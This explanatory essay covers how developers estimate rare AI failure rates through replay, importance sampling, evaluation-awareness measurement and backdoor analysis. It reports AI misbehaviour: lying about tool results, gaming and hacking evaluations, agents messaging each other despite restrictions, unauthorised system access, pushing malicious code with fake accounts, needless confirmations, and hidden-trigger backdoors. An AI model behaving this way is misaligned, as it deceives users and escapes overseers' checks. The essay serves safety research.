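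A tester can partly check the shape of the tail by using results from 1,000 queries to forecast the worst cases in 100,000, then running the 100,000 to compare. A poor match is a clear sign that the extrapolation is unreliable. Even a good match supports it only up to 100,000 queries, and that sample would probably still miss a group that makes up one query in 10 million.

The two methods can also be used together. Importance sampling measures each query's risk, and extrapolation extends the results to more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents its estimates as a complement to extrapolation, since they cover harmful answers in general instead of one fixed sentence.

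## Which situations a general agent should be tested on

Every estimate of a failure probability depends on a stated mix of situations. Testers of self-driving cars have written limits on where the car may drive, recordings of real traffic, simulators based on the laws of physics, and a definition of failure that few people dispute. Testers of a general agent, which accepts almost any task a person can type, have only partial substitutes for these.

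### Limits on use

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a car's maker intends it to drive itself. It might cover mapped streets in one city at up to 50 miles per hour, but exclude heavy snow. A tester can leave heavy snow out of the test, provided the company actually takes its cars off the road when it snows heavily.

A developer can set similar limits for an agent with a narrow job. If a hospital's agent can read appointments but has no permission to change or delete anything, the test needs no deletion scenarios. General agents are harder to limit because people buy them to do many kinds of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dots, a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, as "built to handle everything". The developer of such a product has to learn which situations arise from how people actually use it.

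### Replaying real conversations

For cars, researchers fit models of traffic to recordings of ordinary driving. The closest counterpart for language models is deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, after removing information that identifies the users.
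2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of known ones.
5. Have a grader model count each behaviour on the list. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

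The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours on its list, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. In "calculator hacking", the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

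The sample left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments, Temporary Chats and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. In effect, the forecasts have an operational design domain too, but privacy rules and technical constraints set its limits.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

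The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, got 7 right. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the test, so it could not predict any change.

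The forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that error would give a forecast of about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
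|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 3. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error.

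Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no more accurate than reusing the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers would find it hard to use this advantage on large changes, because they learn which behaviours changed only after the release.

Replay can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. They know of no other new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the evidence for this use of replay comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

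### Changed prompts and an imperfect copy

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This keeps the model and the prompts the same as in real use, so any remaining difference comes from the replay environment.

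Suppose the forecast from the old model's prompts is 4 failures per 100,000 replies, a replay of the new model's prompts gives 6, and the real rate is 30. The real rate is then 7.5 times the forecast. The change in prompts accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of 5.

In the actual data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed it.

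That is encouraging, since a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But the comparison only covers successive versions of a similar product. Even for a single model, rates varied from week to week, and for the typical behaviour they varied more than they did between neighbouring models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

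The replay also stops after one reply, so it cannot show what happens when a user acts on bad advice and comes back for more. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but that result is less reassuring for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on the chatbot.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and real conversations contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. The last column covers tests that give a model opportunities to deceive people or sabotage their work.

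| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The model also classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary coding and maths benchmarks as tests, often from their format.

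Newer models have narrowed this advantage, at least on coding tasks. OpenAI reports that when it replayed such tasks in 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mix of models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

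### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has the private logs that this method needs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to publish in exchange for free access. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the real rates.

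Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were rough but useful. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

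Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, than for the others. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found anything misaligned in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may therefore help predict dangerous behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults such as hallucination could largely determine both rankings. In that case, neither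 ranking is good evidence about rare catastrophes.

### Simulated tools instead of simulated physics

A driving simulator can use the laws of physics to calculate what happens when a car brakes on a wet road, even if nobody has recorded that exact manoeuvre. There are no comparable laws for predicting what a company's database will return to an unusual command. Testing an unreleased agent on the real database could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

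Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model received:

- the transcript of the original run, so that it could return the same result to the same command;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
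- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then had to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

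These results make a realistic test of an agent look feasible, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge. In the later test of GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42.6% of the time. Both figures are averages over mostly uneventful runs. The original transcript helps least when the new model departs from the old one's path, and an agent about to do something destructive may well have already departed from it.

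### What counts as a collision

Engineers seldom disagree about whether a collision happened, because it leaves physical evidence. A log can show just as clearly that an agent deleted a folder, but the deletion is a failure only if the user did not want it.

OpenAI rates the severity of an agent's actions on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the grader flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (about once in 1,600 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (about once in 740). The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

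Some of the flagged cases are debatable. When one user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications, the agent took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had not explicitly allowed this. An engineer in a hurry might have approved it, though a security officer would not have.

Checking a forecast after release does not answer such questions, because the same grader produces both the predicted and observed rates. If it misses half of all lies before and after release, the forecast can match the observed rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

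### Failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Three of the four samples had about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear about once in each. It would appear 15,000 times a day among 3 billion daily messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

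For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the skew, though they leave this to future work. The method would combine replay with importance sampling. The logs would provide the original distribution, which testers of language models have lacked, and the tester would choose the proposal distribution.

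A coding agent that might delete data without approval shows how it could work. Suppose the developer has logs of 100 million sessions. A program marks the 0.1% in which the agent can delete live data and the task involves clearing something up. The developer replays 50,000 marked sessions and 50,000 others. Marked sessions now make up half of the sample instead of a thousandth, so each failure in one has an importance weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the agent wrongly deletes data in 25 marked sessions and in none of the others, the estimate is:

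25 × 0.002 / 100,000 = 0.0000005, or one in 2 million sessions

The relative error is about 20%. Plain replay would need about 50 million sessions to find as many failures.

The unmarked sessions are the weak point of this estimate. By the rule of three, 50,000 replays without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 17,000, which is 120 times the estimate. Suppose the program missed another 0.1% of sessions that are just as dangerous, perhaps because the users wrote "free up some space" and the program searched for "delete". The true failure rate would then be one in a million. There is a 97.5% chance that the 50,000 unmarked replays would contain none of the extra failures, and the estimate would then be half the true rate.

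The developer would also need to restore each session's files, permissions and backups well enough for a deletion to have realistic consequences. OpenAI could replay only the coding tasks whose workspaces it could recover. If tasks that involve outside storage are harder to recover, the most dangerous sessions will be missing from the logs before any sampling begins. Grading also requires knowing whether the user approved the deletion, and that approval may have been given in a meeting rather than in the conversation.

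Finally, the 0.1% has to stay accurate after release. If users give the new agent twice as many clean-up jobs, the real failure rate will be twice the estimate.

### New abilities change what people ask

Changes in how often familiar tasks come up are fairly easy to correct for. A developer who knows the agent's failure rate on each kind of task can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix without running the agent again. A new ability is harder to account for, because people may start to use it for tasks that appear nowhere in the logs.

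Suppose an old agent needed supervision and failed catastrophically in one of every million sessions. Its successor can work alone overnight, and 2% of sessions soon become overnight jobs, which fail catastrophically once in 10,000. The other 98% are as safe as before. The overall failure rate is now about three in a million, but replaying the old sessions would still give an estimate of one in a million, because they include no overnight jobs.

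Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method can handle such a jump in what a model can do. Changes in prompts caused only small errors in their study, but it compared ChatGPT models that people used in broadly similar ways. An always-on agent differs from a chatbot much more than those models differ from each other.

The developer can limit the new ability at first and widen access as records accumulate, much as a robotaxi company adds one city at a time. A trial with 30,000 overnight jobs would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one of the failures in this example. But these failures would affect real users, so the trial makes sense only where the damage can be undone, for instance where the agent works on data with a recent backup.

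### Hostile users

Attacks become more frequent once people hear of a method that works, whereas the frequency of snow doesn't depend on how well cars handle it. The share of hostile users in last month's logs is therefore a poor guide to next month's. OpenAI's samples probably understate even the current share, since someone planning a crime has good reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse to share data.

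A tester who wants a single failure probability has to assume what share of sessions are hostile, as Wang and colleagues did for SCARCE. The next table shows how much the probability depends on that share. In this example, the agent fails by accident once in a million ordinary sessions, and attacks succeed in 10% of hostile sessions.

| Assumed share of hostile sessions | Accidents per million sessions | Successful attacks per million sessions |
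|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1,000 |

The agent is equally safe in every row, yet the total ranges from about 1 to 1,000 failures per million sessions. Adding the two columns hides the accident rate, which is the only figure the developer can measure from recorded use.

For attacks, a more informative measure is how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan measured this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that, on a set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates don't depend on how many attackers there are, but they do depend on how good the attacks were, and new ones may work better.

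Prompt injection also makes the distinction between hostile and ordinary users less clear, because the person who gives the agent its task may be innocent. Suspending suspicious accounts limits how often a malicious user can attempt an attack, but it does not stop attacks from a malicious web page that thousands of other people's agents visit.

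## Failures that react to the test, stay hidden or strike together

Even with a perfect record of what users ask, rare-event methods could give a poor estimate, because they also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use, that the tester can produce the situations in which it fails, and that its failures are independent.

Car testers can usually create the conditions that might cause a failure, since a simulator can put a pedestrian anywhere on the road. They can also usually rely on a car behaving the same way in a test as in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception because engineers had programmed them to cut emissions during laboratory tests. A language model can pick up signs of a test from the text it reads, and it may behave differently as a result even though nobody programmed it to.

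### Why reweighting does not remove the effect of a cue

Suppose that a model behaves differently when it takes a run for a test. In situation x, it fails with probability q_test(x) if it recognises a test and q_real(x) if it does not. It recognises a test of that situation with probability a(x). Its failure probability during testing is then:

t(x) = a(x) × q_test(x) + (1 − a(x)) × q_real(x)

A tester who uses importance sampling draws situations from the proposal g and weights each failure by f(x)/g(x), where f is the deployment distribution. On average, the estimate is:

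sum of g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × t(x) = sum of f(x) × t(x)

The proposal cancels out, so the weights correct for the tester's choice of situations and give an unbiased estimate of how often the model fails under test. But if the model never mistakes real use for a test, the true failure probability is the sum of f(x) × q_real(x), and no weight turns t(x) into q_real(x).

Counting the cue as part of the situation leads to the same conclusion. If every test contains the cue and no real session does, the proposal assigns zero probability to every situation that occurs in real use. This violates the one condition that makes importance sampling unbiased.

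In the next table, an agent wrongly deletes data in one of every 10,000 sessions it judges to be real, and in one of every 10 million it recognises as tests.

| Share of tests that the agent recognises | Measured failure rate | Factor by which the test understates the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 99,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 910,000 | 91 |
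| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |

If a model behaves differently under test than in use, more runs only narrow the error bars around the wrong figure. Splitting and extrapolation have the same problem because they also rely on the model's behaviour under test.

The more tests the model fails to recognise, the less the measured failure rate can understate the true one. Because t(x) is at least (1 − a(x)) × q_real(x), the true rate is at most the measured rate divided by the share of tests that the model does not recognise. If it recognises 40% of them, the true rate is at most about 1.7 times the measured rate.

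That limit assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. Suppose instead that one test session in 1,000 gives the agent a chance to delete live data, and the agent recognises exactly those sessions as staged. Its overall recognition rate is 0.1%, but the test will find almost no failures. Importance sampling and adversarial search fill a test with dangerous situations, which may be the easiest to recognise.

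### How often models recognise tests

Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, according to the model's system card (the developer's technical report). The model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Rates of evaluation awareness measured in 2026 vary widely with the test. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, while OpenAI found a rate of 9.6% when it replayed coding tasks. According to the OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counts of awareness usually rely on what a model writes as it reasons, so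 they miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree on this point. During one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code, and set up fake accounts to add to the pressure. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differ on why newer models behaved better. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better training, but it may not if the newer models were more aware of the evaluation. The test scores alone are consistent with either explanation.

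In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) has a similar doubt about the alignment benchmarks companies publish, because it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

Cues that suggest a test can also make the test overstate the failure rate, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things that it would avoid in ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

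In an update to GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to consider such results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Triggers that a tester cannot produce

A model can also pass every test because the tests never include the situation in which it fails. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that pretends to be benign until it receives one particular input, then causes harm. Testers will not find this failure if they do not know about that input or cannot create it.

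*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can type a false date, but a capable model might change its behavior only after detecting signs that are harder to fake, such as years of unfamiliar news.

The center also mentions cryptographic puzzles. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from a product with hundreds of digits is extremely hard. A model could check every input for the two prime factors of a published number and misbehave only when it finds them.

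None of the methods described so far would work on such a model. No practical proposal distribution would produce the primes. An almost correct prime has no more effect than a random number, so splitting and extrapolation would have no near misses to work from.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

The Alignment Research Center proposes calculating the failure probability from the model's internals, without finding any input that causes a failure. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one random input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while plain sampling would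 need about 10^18.

This estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a hidden trigger switches them all on together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The calculation therefore has to track how the parts of a network depend on each other. In the center's example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. But a method that summarises one layer at a time doesn't record how the first result depends on the input, so it treats the two results as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

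Even rough estimates of failure probability could be useful. The center argues that a model which behaves well only until it has an opportunity to cause harm will occasionally misclassify a test as such an opportunity. Its failure probability in tests would be tiny, but still far higher than that of a benign model, which would have to produce a complex harmful plan by accident. Estimating these probabilities requires a detector with at least some chance of recognising the harm, and the center does not yet know how to build a reliable one.

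So far, the method works best on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm estimates the average output without running any inputs through the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and some finer statistics, until it reaches the output.

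In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value near the end of a network exceeds a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to reach that precision.

The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. For estimating average outputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

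Language models are far deeper than this, and training gives their weights a structure that the algorithm was not designed to handle. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks and inputs from real data, instead of a known formula, as key challenges. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer, but not a full solution. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small language models, importance sampling was more accurate than the methods that extrapolated from activations.

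The center ultimately hopes to build a formal explanation of a network while the network trains. The explanation could be as large as the network itself, and people might not be able to understand it, but an algorithm could use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Building it might take as much computation as training the network, which the center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. Nobody has yet built such an explanation for a language model.

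### Failures that need no trigger

Many feared failures do not depend on a secret input. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model could fail with a constant low probability, rare enough never to appear in training but likely to occur during a much longer deployment. The sycophancy in OpenAI's update and Waymo's school bus fault both appeared in ordinary use. Testers can find such failures by sampling enough of the right situations.

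Ordinary training also has no obvious way to tie harmful behaviour to a single unguessable input that never appears during training. Such a trigger would suggest that somebody planted it or that the model was planning ahead. The importance of the center's argument therefore depends largely on how likely sabotage and deliberate deception are. A developer who finds no failures by sampling has learned something about accidental failures, but much less about sabotage or deception.

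### A thousand failures in one hour

The expected number of failures is the same whether they are scattered or clustered, but the chance of a very bad day is not. Suppose an agent runs a billion sessions a year with a failure probability of one in a million. That gives 1,000 expected failures a year in both of these cases:

- Scattered: each session fails or succeeds independently.
- Clustered: about once a year, at random, some event makes 1,000 sessions fail within an hour.

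If failures come in independent batches of equal size, the standard deviation of the yearly count is the square root of the product of the batch size and the expected number of failures per year.

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year without failures | almost zero | 37% |
| Chance of at least 2,000 failures in a year | almost zero | 26% |
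| Chance of a first month without failures | almost zero | 92% |

If each failure wipes out a hospital's records and engineers can restore ten hospitals a day, they can keep up with the scattered failures, which average fewer than three a day. After a cluster, the last hospital waits 100 days for its records to be restored.

Clusters also weaken the evidence from a clean record. The agent runs about 83 million sessions in its first month. If the sessions were independent and none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 28 million. But the clustered agent, with a true rate of one in a million, has a 92% chance of getting through the month without a failure. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent opportunities for the event. Showing with 95% confidence that the event happens no more than once a year takes about three years without a failure,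 however many sessions the agent runs.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that a surge of these requests had caused a backlog. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably not have revealed the problem, because the delays arose when many cars needed help at once.

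Copies of an AI agent have even more in common, since they run on the same model and often use the same tools. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Counting these as hundreds of independent failures would make the estimated failure rate seem far more precise than it is.

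The four Claude incidents also had a common cause, because the same partner had built all the evaluations. Anthropic found the first three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It then discovered a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, so it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Four incidents in that larger set is a rate of about one in 120 million. Neither rate is a good forecast, since the next incident depends mainly on whether somebody makes another configuration mistake.

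### Agents that copy each other's failures

A power cut or a misconfiguration affects many systems from outside. Agents that can communicate may also pick up a failure, such as cheating on a task, from one another. Preventing that communication can be hard. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through an old wiki website during an evaluation, despite restrictions on such contact.

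Copying would raise the expected number of failures as well as how much that number varies. Suppose an agent working alone cheats in one task out of 1,000, and each cheat in a team leads to an average of 0.9 further cheats. The original cheat leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, including the original. The team's rate is one in 100, ten times the rate expected from testing agents alone. If each cheat led to more than one other on average, cheating could spread through most of the team.

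### What a "low risk" rating rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to cause harm unnoticed. Its later claims draw on experience with earlier models, tests of alignment and safeguards. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

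In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

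The review was relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

A low-risk claim that rests on a model's limited capability may not hold for the next model. Suppose tests can show only that a model has at most a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and that a seriously misaligned model would succeed in causing a catastrophe one time in 1,000. The risk is then at most one in 10,000. If a seriously misaligned successor would succeed one time in ten and the tests are no better, the upper limit on the risk rises to one in 100, even though nobody has observed any new misbehaviour.

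The limits on capability may already be loosening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger from models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
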